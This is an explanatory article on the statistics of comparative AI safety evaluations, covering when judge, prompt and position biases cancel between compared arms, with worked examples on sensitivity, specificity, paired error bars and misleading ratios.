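# Comparative AI safety evaluations: when shared judge, prompt and position biases cancel, and when they do not

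## Why do safety evaluations compare arms instead of trusting a single score?

An AI safety evaluation measures how often a model does things its developer or a regulator doesn't want it to do. An evaluator sends the model a set of requests, many of them asking for help with something harmful, and counts how many of the answers are unacceptable. According to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a second language model with written grading instructions now scores open-ended answers by default. The person, simple classifier or language model that scores the answers is called the judge.

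Suppose a developer gives a model safety training, meaning extra training intended to make it decline harmful requests, and wants to know whether the training worked. The developer sends the same 1,000 harmful requests to the model before and after the training, and a language-model judge marks each of the 2,000 answers harmful or not. The two versions of the model are the arms of the comparison. In other evaluations, the arms are two different models, two attacks on one model, or one model with and without a trigger phrase in the request. Suppose also that 300 of the answers from before the training and 100 of those from after it are truly harmful, though the developer can't see this. The training has cut the share of harmful answers by 20 percentage points.

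Those 20 points are the estimand, the true quantity that the comparison is meant to estimate. The developer has only an estimate, computed from the judge's marks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, illustrate this gap with an imaginary oracle that applies the definition of harm without mistakes. Evaluators want the oracle's verdicts but have to rely on an imperfect judge. The paper also gives a medical example of two arms with different estimands. Nobody would accept a comparison of two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part. The developer would make the same mistake by marking the earlier answers under last year's harm policy and the later ones under this year's.

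Even a plain percentage can estimate either of two quantities. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. In the example, the developer has to decide whether the 20 points concern only these 1,000 requests or all requests of their kind. A claim about all such requests needs wider error bars.

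### What a single score depends on

Much of a trained model's score comes from choices that have nothing to do with the model, which is a problem if the developer publishes that score without a comparison.

A safety score depends partly on which requests are tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a benchmark that OpenAI built around cases its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It includes earlier models' scores for comparison, but cautions against comparing its scores directly with those in older cards, because policies, graders and datasets have changed since. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports automated safety results only as changes from the previous model. The new model scored 0.4 points better on text and 5.4 points worse across languages.

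The choice of judge can also affect a score. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten language models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences under different instructions and rating scales, and compared the ratings with those of human annotators. The average deviation was only 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but changing the rating scale alone could shift the measured bias by up to 0.93 points. Judges using a scale from −3 to 3 tended to rate toxicity too high, probably because a zero in the middle reads as "neutral". In a second task, the judges marked answers as correct or incorrect and were right 96.5% of the time on average. Yet switching the judge model could change the share of errors that were false positives by as much as 56.1 percentage points, so two judges can be about equally accurate and still push a score in opposite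 directions.

Few researchers check which way their judge is biased. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of language-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a language-model judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

Two numbers describe the errors of a judge that answers yes or no. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it clears. Give the judge in the example a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so that it misses one harmful answer in ten and raises a false alarm on one harmless answer in twenty. The developer then gets these counts:

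| | Before training | After training | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful answers | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 270 | 90 | |
| Harmless answers flagged | 35 | 45 | |
| Total flagged | 305 | 135 | 170 |

The trained model scores 13.5% when the true rate is 10%, and a third of its flagged answers are false alarms. The error is larger with a worse judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that mistakes 30% of true negatives for positives. That judge would score a model that never gave a harmful answer as 30% harmful.

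The observed drop is more accurate than the observed level, at 17 points against a true 20. The ratio, 0.85, equals the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one. This quantity is called Youden's J, and it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When a judge has the same error rates in both arms, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by J.

A judge that estimates a single model's violation rate poorly can still be the better choice for comparing models. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) tested two real judges of safety violations on 1,000 answers with trusted labels, 83 of them true violations. Judge A had a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, which gives a J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of 0.61. It flagged 196 answers, more than twice the true number. Judge B, with a sensitivity of 0.57 and a specificity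 of 0.92, flagged 116, so its estimated violation rate of 11.6% was much closer to the true 8.3%. But B's J is only 0.49, so it would preserve about half of a true difference between two models, while A would preserve about three fifths. B's estimate is closer partly by luck, because its 36 missed violations offset some of its 69 false alarms.

### Noise and bias

Two kinds of error separate the estimate from the estimand, and more data helps with only one of them.

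Noise is random scatter. The model may answer the same request differently on a second try, the judge may score the same answer differently, and another 1,000 requests drawn in the same way would give a slightly different count. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the scatter in answers to a given question "prediction noise" and the scatter from the choice of questions "data noise". Neither is small, and in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 44.7% of the variance in scores for single answers was noise within the same question. But noise averages out as the number of requests grows. The standard error of the 13.5% score is about 1.1 points with 1,000 requests and would be about 0.11 points with 100,000.

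Bias is error in a consistent direction, so averaging over more requests does not remove it. The judge in the example overstates the trained model's harmful share by 3.5 percentage points. With 1,000 requests, the usual 95% interval runs from 11.4% to 15.6%, which already excludes the true share. With 100,000 requests, it runs from 13.3% to 13.7%, which makes the developer more confident in the wrong estimate.

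Ordinary 95% intervals leave out the variation that comes from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analyzed data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model answers, and found that these intervals covered the right value less and less often as the sample grew. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites the same work as finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

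An evaluator can measure the bias in a score and correct for it, but measuring it requires paying for human labels. Comparing two arms is cheaper, and much of its appeal is that the evaluator doesn't need to know how large the bias is. If the bias shifts both scores by the same amount, subtracting one from the other removes it.

### The score as a sum

Graded scores make the subtraction easier to see than yes-or-no marks do. Let the judge read the two answers to a request side by side and rate the harmfulness of each from 1 to 7. Each rating is then a sum:

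score = true quality + prompt effect + judge effect + position effect + noise

Here, true quality means how harmful the answer really is. The prompt effect is what the request itself adds to the rating, since an alarming topic can make any answer look worse. The judge effect is the judge's general severity. The position effect is what an answer gains or loses from its place in the pair. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists this position bias among twelve biases of language-model judges, along with a preference for longer answers and for answers with citations, even invented ones.

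Subtracting the later score from the earlier one gives:

observed drop = true drop + (difference in prompt effects) + (difference in judge effects) + (difference in position effects) + (difference in noise)

A bias that adds the same amount to both ratings cancels when one rating is subtracted from the other, however large the bias is. Suppose that for one request the earlier answer has a true harmfulness of 5 and the later answer has a true harmfulness of 2. The topic adds 0.5 to both ratings, and the judge's severity adds 0.4 to both. The judge sees the earlier answer first, which adds 0.3 to that answer's rating only. If there is no noise, the ratings are 6.2 and 2.9. Both are too high, but the gap between them is 3.3, close to the true gap of 3. The remaining error of 0.3 comes from the order in which the judge saw the answers, since the effects of topic and severity cancel.

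Noise does not cancel either. When the noise in the two scores is independent, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances, and the evaluator has to reduce it by averaging over many requests. With yes-or-no marks, an equal error rate in both arms shrinks the difference instead of canceling, which is why the developer saw 17 points and not 20.

The same applies to reward models, which are trained on human preferences to give higher numerical scores to responses that people would like better. A reward model might give the earlier answer −1.3 and the later refusal 2.1. Such scores generally have no natural zero, so neither number means much alone, and the evaluator uses the gap of 3.4.

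*CyclicJudge* (2026) treats a score as the sum of the evaluated model's mean, separate terms for the test scenario, the particular answer and the judge, and a residual. In this breakdown, a bias shared by every judge on the panel becomes part of the evaluated model's mean, so averaging over judges cannot reveal it. The residual contains all the interactions, which are cases where the size of one effect depends on another.

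Four designs try to make the brackets zero:

- Giving both arms the same prompts makes the prompt effect equal within each pair of answers, and the evaluator works with the within-pair difference, one score minus the other.
- Swapping the order means showing the judge every pair twice, as *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) did with paired texts from 13 models; in the example above the second showing gives a gap of 2.7, and the average of the two is the true 3.
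- A matched judge is the same judge, with the same instructions, applied to both arms, so that its severity is the same for each.
- A difference-in-differences takes the change between two conditions in one arm and subtracts the same change in a comparison arm: if a trigger phrase raises the harmful share by 8 points in the trained model and by 3 in the untrained one, the result is 5.

### When the halves are unequal

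All four designs assume that the judge effect is equal across arms, and safety training gives some reason to doubt this. The training changes how answers look as well as how harmful they are. A refusal may be short and apologetic where the earlier answer was a numbered list of instructions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that refusals with a different format from compliant answers can introduce systematic scoring artefacts. If so, the judge effect differs before and after training, even with the same judge and instructions. It can also differ between arms when a judge favours its own outputs and comes from the same model family as one of the arms.

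There is also evidence that effects on a score do not simply add up. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) attributed 8.7% of the variance in judges' scores to the choice of judge, 1.2% to the style of the judge's instructions, and 5.6% to the interaction between the two. The effect of a given style of instructions therefore depended heavily on the judge. This is only indirect evidence here, because the interaction is between judge and instructions rather than between judge and arm. Still, it suggests that simple addition is a convenient assumption that evaluators should check.

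Even a small difference in judge error between arms can reverse the result. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example using a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity as the one above, 0.90 and 0.95, except that its sensitivity is three percentage points lower in one arm. A true improvement of 2.0 points then appears as a loss of 0.25 points.

The same doubt applies to real reports. Google DeepMind reviewed flagged content by hand and found that the losses were overwhelmingly either false positives or not egregious. False alarms equally common in both models would cancel out of the 5.4-point multilingual decline. The model card does not separate worse answers from extra false alarms, so a reader cannot tell how much of the decline is real.

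A scoring error that is the same in both arms is a shared bias, and one that differs between them is an arm-dependent bias. Evaluators who rely on the difference between arms assume that their biases are shared and therefore cancel. If a bias is larger in one arm, the excess remains in the result, so evaluators need a way to detect it.

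## What exactly must be true for a shared bias to cancel?

Subtracting one arm's score from the other's removes a judge's bias if three things are true. The bias is the same size in both arms. It adds a fixed amount to each score, on the scale used for the subtraction, and does not stretch or compress the range of scores. The evaluator has not used the biased scores to choose which outputs to compare.

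The algebra is short. Let T1 be the true average score in the treated arm, for instance the model after safety training, and T0 the true average in the control arm. Let b1 and b0 be the judge's average error in each arm. Then:

observed difference = (T1 + b1) − (T0 + b0) = (T1 − T0) + (b1 − b0)

Only the gap between b1 and b0 matters, so if a judge is exactly right about one arm and 0.2 points off about the other, the result is off by 0.2 points. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) derives the same identity and concludes that evaluators should validate the difference they plan to report, because a judge's overall accuracy doesn't determine whether b1 equals b0.

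A judge can treat both arms alike and still shift their scores by different amounts. IARC's *Information bias*, a methods chapter from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, distinguishes location bias, which shifts every measurement by the same amount, from scale bias, which depends on the true value. In its example of a food questionnaire, men who ate 68.3 grams of protein a day would report 55.1 grams on average, according to the fitted relation, and men who ate 158.3 grams would report 96.9. The same tendency to under-report thus shrinks a true gap of 90 grams to about 42. A judge that avoids the ends of a 1-to-7 scale would similarly shrink the measured difference in harmfulness between the arms.

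Selection can also stop a shared bias from cancelling. The errors b1 and b0 are averages over all the outputs in an arm, and an evaluator who keeps only the high-scoring outputs keeps a disproportionate share of the overrated ones. An attack that generates many responses and submits the one the judge scores highest applies this selection in one arm only, so the two arms' errors need not match. Even purely random errors can distort the results when scores determine which data are kept. Schultzberg works through a company log that contains only the product changes that scored above average in offline tests. In that log, the usual correction for noise made the offline score look like a perfect predictor of the effect on users, when it explained only 60% of the variance.

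### What a yes-or-no judge does to a difference

A yes-or-no judge's average error depends on what share of the answers are truly positive, meaning that they have the property the judge is meant to detect, such as being harmful or being good. The judge can miss only positive answers and can raise false alarms only on the others, so its errors are never a fixed amount added to each answer.

Let p be the true share of positives in an arm, Se the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The judge flags a share Se of the positives and a share 1 − Sp of the rest:

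observed rate = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Now give each arm its own values, with the subscript 1 for treated and 0 for control, and subtract the control rate from the treated rate. Writing Se1 as Se0 + (Se1 − Se0), doing the same for Sp1, and collecting terms gives:

observed difference = J0 × (p1 − p0) + (Se1 − Se0) × p1 − (Sp1 − Sp0) × (1 − p1)

J0 is Youden's J in the control arm. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both arms, every term after the J0 term is zero, so the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by J0. It has the correct sign as long as J0 is above zero.

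A shared bias cancels when it is the same size in both measurements, even if it is not zero. In the safety-training example, the judge's error rates stayed the same but its bias grew. Before training, it made 35 false alarms and 30 misses, so it overstated the harmful share by 0.5 points. After training, it made 45 false alarms and 10 misses, so it overstated the share by 3.5 points. The observed drop of 17 points was therefore 3 points too small. The bias grew because training left fewer harmful answers to miss and more harmless ones to flag by mistake. As Crayton notes, equal sensitivity and specificity do not imply equal bias when the true rates differ.

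If error rates are equal across arms and p1 equals p0, the observed difference is zero on average, however poor the judge. The evaluator can trust the direction of a difference but not its size. Dividing the observed difference by J corrects the size if trusted human labels are available to estimate J, although Schultzberg notes that this can't restore the statistical power lost to the judge's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* describes the extreme case of a judge that marks every response correct. This judge has a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and a J of 0. Its error rates are equal across arms, but it scores every pair of models as a tie.

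### How three points of sensitivity reverse a result

The formula accounts for the sign reversal in Schultzberg's example of a customer-support agent built on a language model. The judge again has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. It decides whether each reply resolves the customer's problem correctly, so a positive is a good reply. A change to the agent raises the true pass rate from 63% to 65%.

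| | Control | Treated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 63.00% | 65.00% | +2.00 points |
| Observed, equal errors | 58.55% | 60.25% | +1.70 points |
| Observed, sensitivity 0.87 in treated arm | 58.55% | 58.30% | −0.25 points |

If the judge recognises good replies from the changed agent 87% of the time instead of 90%, the measured gain falls by 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points, from the 1.7 expected with equal errors to −0.25. A gap in sensitivity of about 2.6 points would be enough to erase the measured gain. Such a gap could arise because the changed agent writes in a style that the judge likes less.

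More data doesn't help. Schultzberg also considers a true gain of 1.6 points, with a control pass rate of 60%, 1,000 tasks per arm and the same three-point shortfall in sensitivity. The observed difference then has the wrong sign 58% of the time. With 100,000 tasks per arm, the same arithmetic gives a wrong sign about 99% of the time, treating the two samples as independent. With equal errors, noise alone would produce the wrong sign about 27% of the time at 1,000 tasks per arm and practically never at 100,000.

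There is a limit to the damage. The weights p1 and 1 − p1 add up to one, so the distortion can't exceed the larger of the two gaps between arms:

| observed difference − J0 × true difference | ≤ the larger of |Se1 − Se0| and |Sp1 − Sp0|

An evaluator who knows J0 and can put a ceiling on those gaps can work backwards from the observed difference to the range of possible true effects. In the support-agent example, with a ceiling of 3 points, the observed −0.25 fits any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2 points, which leaves the direction almost entirely open. In the safety-training example, the same ceiling puts the true drop between 16.5 and 23.5 points, given the observed drop of 17. Leaving noise aside, the observed direction is correct whenever the observed difference is larger than the ceiling on the gaps. Small improvements between successive versions of a model are the results most at risk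 of having the wrong direction.

Which kind of error matters most depends on how common the outcome is, because the formula multiplies the sensitivity gap by p1 and the specificity gap by 1 − p1. The sensitivity gap matters more when the pass rate is 65%, but the specificity gap matters far more when the outcome is a rare harm. Suppose that safety training halves the share of harmful answers from 4% to 2%, and that the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 in both arms but its specificity is 0.95 before training and 0.93 after. The observed rates are then 8.4% and 8.7%, so the halving looks like a slight increase. Raising sensitivity to 1.00 in the trained arm would change the result by only 0.2 points. Goldberg (1975), in *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias*, reached a similar conclusion from medical screening, where false positive rates, and especially the difference between them, caused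 most of the bias in a difference between two proportions.

### Unequal errors in a real evaluation

Crayton looked for this problem in a test of whether pressure makes models invent facts. Six models answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist. Some follow-up prompts neutrally asked the model to reconsider, while others pushed it towards a confident answer. An automatic pipeline marked each response that made an unsupported claim, using rules and, for ambiguous cases, a language-model judge. A separate language model, Mistral Large 3, supplied the reference labels.

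In a balanced sample of 288 responses, the pipeline had a high F1 score of 0.916. (F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are truly positive with the share of positive responses that the pipeline flags, and 1 is perfect.) But its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt condition to 33.3% under another.

Crayton then compared prompts on 300 matched cases. A prompt that only expressed certainty about the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over the neutral prompt according to the pipeline's labels, but by 2.3 points according to the reference labels, with a 95% interval that included zero. A more forceful prompt, which also insisted that the invented thing existed, raised the rate by 11.3 points according to the pipeline and 7.0 according to the reference labels. In a third comparison, the two estimates agreed to within 0.3 points. The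 pipeline's F1 score did not indicate which comparisons were accurate.

A language model produced the reference labels, so they may contain errors. The sample had only 48 responses per condition, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the spread in false positive rates. The 7.0-point overstatement in the first comparison is better supported, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8 points.

### The same problem in epidemiology

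Medical researchers worked out this algebra first, and Crayton traces it to a 1954 paper by Irwin Bross on misclassified data. Epidemiologists call misclassification non-differential when the chance of error is the same in the groups they compare, and differential when it isn't. Arm-dependent bias in a yes-or-no judge is differential misclassification of the outcome.

IARC gives an example similar to the support agent. Women who work night shifts may attend breast cancer screening less often, so doctors may miss or delay more diagnoses among them. Diagnosis is then less sensitive in the exposed group, which makes night work look safer than it is. IARC's general rule is that non-differential errors in the outcome usually pull the estimate towards no effect, while differential errors can push it either way. The rule for non-differential errors describes an average over many studies, so a single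 study can still overstate an effect by chance.

People often use this rule to defend noisy judges, arguing that mistakes only dilute an effect, so the real effect must be at least as large as the observed one. This argument works only if the judge's error rates are equal across arms, so an evaluator who hasn't checked that can't treat the observed effect as a lower bound on the real one.

Sometimes the judge's errors put outputs in the wrong arm of the comparison. *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals by deployed models, groups responses by whether a language-model judge labels them as refusals. The distortion from mislabelling again depends on whether the errors are related to the outcome. The study therefore calculates how much outcome-related mislabelling would reverse the sign of each of its results.

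### Why ratios do not cancel

Safety results often come as ratios. A developer may announce that training halved the rate of harmful answers, or a red team that a new attack works twice as often as an old one. Division does not remove what subtraction removes, even when the judge's errors are exactly equal in both arms. The judge below has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 throughout, and the true rate always doubles:

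| True rates | Observed rates | True difference | Observed difference | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 22.0% and 39.0% | 20 points | 17 points | 1.77 |
| 2% and 4% | 6.7% and 8.4% | 2 points | 1.7 points | 1.25 |
| 0.2% and 0.4% | 5.17% and 5.34% | 0.2 points | 0.17 points | 1.03 |

The difference keeps 85% of its true size in every row, but the ratio becomes less accurate as the harm becomes rarer. At true rates of 2% and 4%, false alarms add almost 5 points to both arms. Subtraction removes nearly all of that, but a ratio keeps it in both the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the result towards 1, so a model that has become twice as harmful appears only 25% worse. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* gives a medical example with the same error rates, in which true rates of 5% and 10% produce an observed ratio of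 1.46.

Missed cases have the opposite effect. If the judge never raises a false alarm, the observed rate is Se × p, so an equal sensitivity in both arms cancels in the ratio but still shrinks the difference. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a difference, and a judge that misses a tenth of all harmful answers shifts both arms by the same amount on that scale. The bias cancels because it is additive on the scale being subtracted, whereas a false alarm rate is not additive on the log scale.

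Ratios therefore need nearly perfect specificity. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated studies that summarise a vaccine's effect as an odds ratio, which approximates a ratio of rates when the disease is rare. With perfect specificity and equal sensitivity, the median bias was 1 to 3%. A specificity of 0.99 biased the estimate towards no effect in every scenario, by 8% to 38%. Few judges of open-ended answers are likely to reach a specificity of 0.99.

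In a real drug trial, correcting for measurement error changed the ratio much more than the difference. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) reanalysed a trial of sildenafil (Viagra) that counted a man as a responder if he scored above a cutoff on a questionnaire. The questionnaire had a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.88, which gives a J of 0.85, the same as the judge in the table. Correcting for its errors raised the difference between drug and placebo from 34 percentage points to about 40, and the ratio from 3.47 to 18.84. The corrected ratio is unreliable because it rests on an estimated 2.6 true responders out of 115 men on placebo, and a small change in the assumed specificity would change it greatly. That instability is a reason to distrust ratios of rare outcomes.

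For a rare harm, a difference in percentage points is safer to report, but a drop of 1.7 points sounds minor even when it represents half of all the harm. Publishing both observed rates and the judge's false positive rate lets readers see how much of each rate could be false alarms.

### Floors and ceilings

On average, the observed rates in the table can't fall below 5%, because the judge flags one in twenty harmless answers, or rise above 90%, because it misses one in ten harmful answers. A developer who keeps making a model safer will see its score level off just above 5% and may conclude that the training has stopped working.

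Graded scales have hard limits too. Suppose a severe judge adds 1 point to every rating on a scale from 1 to 7. If an earlier answer has a true harmfulness of 5 and a later one has 2, the judge rates them 6 and 3, and the gap of 3 is correct. If the true values are 6.5 and 4, the ratings would be 7.5 and 5, but the scale stops at 7, so the gap is 2 instead of 2.5. The judge is equally severe towards both answers, but the scale cuts off part of the bias in one arm. This happens most often in comparisons where evaluators expect large effects, because one arm is then near the end of the scale.

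The test itself can also impose a limit. If two models refuse every request in a set, their true compliance rates on that set are both zero, and a perfect judge would find no difference between them even if one would give way under slightly more pressure. Near such a limit, a one-point improvement doesn't always mean the same thing. Schultzberg warns of a related problem in product tests, where a ceiling on quality breaks the assumption that a given gain in the offline score always predicts the same gain for users. Better judging can't remove a limit in the test, so the evaluator needs harder requests.

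## What does giving both arms the same prompts cancel?

Giving both arms the same prompts removes differences in prompt difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* illustrates this with exams. If one model scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. In a safety evaluation, a hard prompt is one that tends to draw out a harmful answer. A developer who tested the old model on last year's attack prompts and the new model on this year's could not separate the effect of the training from the effect of the prompts.

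The developer can also remove this bias by drawing a separate random sample for each arm from one pool of prompts. The difference in difficulty is then zero on average, though one sample will usually be a little harder by chance. Using the same prompts for both arms removes that chance difference too, but the error bar reflects this only if the developer computes it from the difference between the two arms' results on each prompt.

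Analysing the results in pairs changes the error bar but not the estimate. In the safety-training example, subtracting the scores prompt by prompt and averaging the 1,000 differences gives the same observed drop of 17 points.

### The correlation term

The standard treatment for language models comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Let A and B be the two arms' scores on a prompt, SD their standard deviations across prompts, r the correlation between them, and n the number of prompts. Then:

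variance of the mean difference = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × r × SD(A) × SD(B)] / n

The correlation is positive when both arms tend to do badly on the same prompts. An unpaired analysis leaves out the last term, so it treats the arms as if they had answered unrelated prompts.

In Miller's example, each model's score on a question is its probability of answering correctly, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each variance is then 1/12, so the unpaired variance per question is 1/6. When the two variances are equal, the paired variance is 1 − r times the unpaired one, where r is the correlation between the models' scores. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the variance to 1/12, the same reduction as doubling the number of prompts. Miller gives the paired variance as 1/9, a cut of one third, but this is an arithmetic slip; 1/9 would require a correlation of one third. Miller's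 own table of fictional results agrees with the formula. In it, two models with standard errors of 0.7 points and a correlation of 0.5 have a paired standard error of 0.7, where the unpaired one would be 1.0.

In the safety-training example, suppose the judge flags both answers to 115 requests, only the earlier answer to 190, and only the later answer to 20. The standard error of the 17-point drop is 1.8 points unpaired and 1.3 points paired. Pairing narrows the 95% interval from 13.4–20.6 to 14.4–19.6. The narrower interval excludes the true drop of 20 points because pairing does not remove the judge's error.

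The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. Safety test sets often contain one harmful request reworded many times, and an arm that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Miller therefore gives a second formula that treats related questions as a cluster. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for clusters tripled the standard error of a model's score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* deals with the same problem by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases.

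### Why the gain from pairing varies

Pairing removes the variation that comes from shared difficulty. It can't remove the chance involved in each answer, because two models' random choices on the same prompt are independent. Take Miller's evenly spread probabilities again, but now score each answer as simply right or wrong, and let the two arms agree perfectly on which prompts are hard. The variance of the difference, per prompt, is then:

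| | One answer per prompt | Average of ten answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Paired | 0.33 | 0.03 |

Pairing removes only a third of the variance with one answer per prompt, even though the arms agree perfectly. With ten answers per prompt, it removes five sixths.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports a similar pattern for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models that solve about half the problems would have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. Either pairing or averaging several answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Across many benchmarks, chance in the answers typically accounted for most of the noise left after pairing, so averaging helped a great deal. These benchmarks all score correctness, so chance could account for a different share of the noise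 in safety evaluations.

The gain also depends on how alike the arms are. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) constructs a case where a new model's scores are almost identical to the old one's, and pairing cuts the variance by a factor of 201. Real models from different developers are less alike. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on 1,497 exam questions. Pairing cut the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 to 1.3 points, but five of the 15 comparisons were significant with or without it. Only three remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

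Pairing helps least when one arm is near its floor or ceiling. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, tested 44 image classifiers on clean and altered versions of the same images. The ratio of paired to unpaired variance was about 0.32 for digital alterations such as added noise, 0.55 for photographs of the images on a screen, and 0.87 for photographs of printed copies. It reached 0.98 in the worst print conditions, where the classifiers got nearly every altered image wrong. The scores in that arm hardly varied, and the correlation term is small when either arm's standard deviation is small.

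Successful safety training creates the same situation. If training cuts the share of harmful answers from 30% to 1%, pairing can reduce the variance by 6% at most, even if every prompt that still gets a harmful answer also got one before. Pairing reduces the variance much more when the two versions fail at similar rates.

The correlation can also be negative, for example if one attack works mainly on requests about chemistry and another mainly on requests about hacking. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) notes that pairing can then raise the variance. The paired error bar is still correct for arms that share prompts, and the unpaired one would be too narrow.

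### Prompts that differ in one attribute

In some evaluations, the arms use the same model but different prompts. The evaluator writes each prompt twice, changing one attribute. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* varied the gender of a message's recipient in this way. A typical prompt asked for a persuasive message to "my female coworker" or "my male coworker" about swapping lunch shifts. There were 150 such requests for messages and 150 for political arguments. A language-model judge compared the two texts on a scale from −3 to 3 in each of 19 categories, including politeness, directness and emotional appeal. For all 13 models, the texts aimed at women tended to be warmer and more polite, and those aimed at men more direct and assertive.

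Each pair holds the topic, the task and the model fixed, so none of these can explain the difference. But changing the recipient also changes the words in the answer, and a judge that rates any text containing "woman" as warmer would have an arm-dependent bias. The researchers therefore replaced the gendered words in one model's texts with neutral ones and ran the judge again. Across the 19 categories, the new results had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with the originals. This is good evidence that gendered words did not produce the pattern. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because a rank correlation would be 1 even if removing the words had halved every difference.

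Refusals can leave some prompts without a pair of responses to compare. The researchers excluded three of the 13 models from the part of the study on political arguments because they refused too many requests. In a second experiment, prompts gave either a sincere or a pretended reason for a request. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 35% of the prompts with a pretended reason, so the researchers excluded it too. This makes sense in a study of writing style, but in a safety evaluation, a refusal in only one arm may be the effect the evaluator wants to measure, and discarding those pairs would hide it.

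Editing an attribute in a prompt also changes the wording, and models react to wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. It changed its answer almost as often, 14.1% of the time, when they paraphrased a sentence and left the gender alone, so the first figure is weak evidence of gender bias. They call each edit a compound treatment because it combines the attribute with the particular words that express it.

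Part of the problem is that a rate of changed answers ignores the direction of each change. When a rewording randomly raises some scores and lowers others, the changes cancel in an average of signed differences, such as the persuasion study's category scores, but add up in a count of all changes. The persuasion study's total "gender gap" for each model sums the absolute sizes of the 19 differences, so it would be above zero even for a model whose texts varied only by chance.

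Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the effect of the edit with that of a paraphrase that changes about as much of the text. When they applied this control to an earlier medical study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. Chance alone would produce about six at a 5% threshold. The method can still detect real effects, since it found a clear gender bias in how models guess people's occupations from their biographies. Research on reward models applies the matched-pair idea to responses by rewriting an answer to change one attribute.

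### When a prompt suits one arm better

Giving both arms the same prompts cancels the prompts' effect only if they help or hurt both arms equally. Besides the question, a prompt may include a template that sets the answer's format, a system prompt with standing instructions, and examples or other elicitation (methods for drawing out a model's full ability). If any of these suits one arm better, the prompt effect differs between arms, which statisticians call a prompt-by-model interaction.

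Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested six models on seven benchmarks with five prompting methods. Changing the method altered the ranking on five of the benchmarks. The table compares two of the models under the default prompt and under one that asks for step-by-step reasoning:

| Benchmark and prompt | o3 Mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Sonnet's lead |
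|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions), default | 77.1% | 76.3% | −0.8 points |
| MMLU-Pro, step by step | 76.2% | 79.7% | +3.5 points |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations), default | 34.0% | 21.0% | −13.0 points |
| MedCalc-Bench, step by step | 34.2% | 35.3% | +1.1 points |

Every row is a fair comparison in that both models got the same prompt. The scores have margins of about 3 points either way, so the reversal on MMLU-Pro could be partly chance, but the 14-point swing on MedCalc-Bench is far too large for that. The default prompt held back only Sonnet, probably because o3 Mini is a reasoning model that already works through a problem before answering, so an instruction to do so adds little.

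Prompt changes that should make no difference can reorder models. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) ranked seven models on questions about images, using 48 equivalent prompt formats. On one benchmark, one model ranked anywhere from first to nearly last depending on the format, though on another benchmark the ranking was fairly stable.

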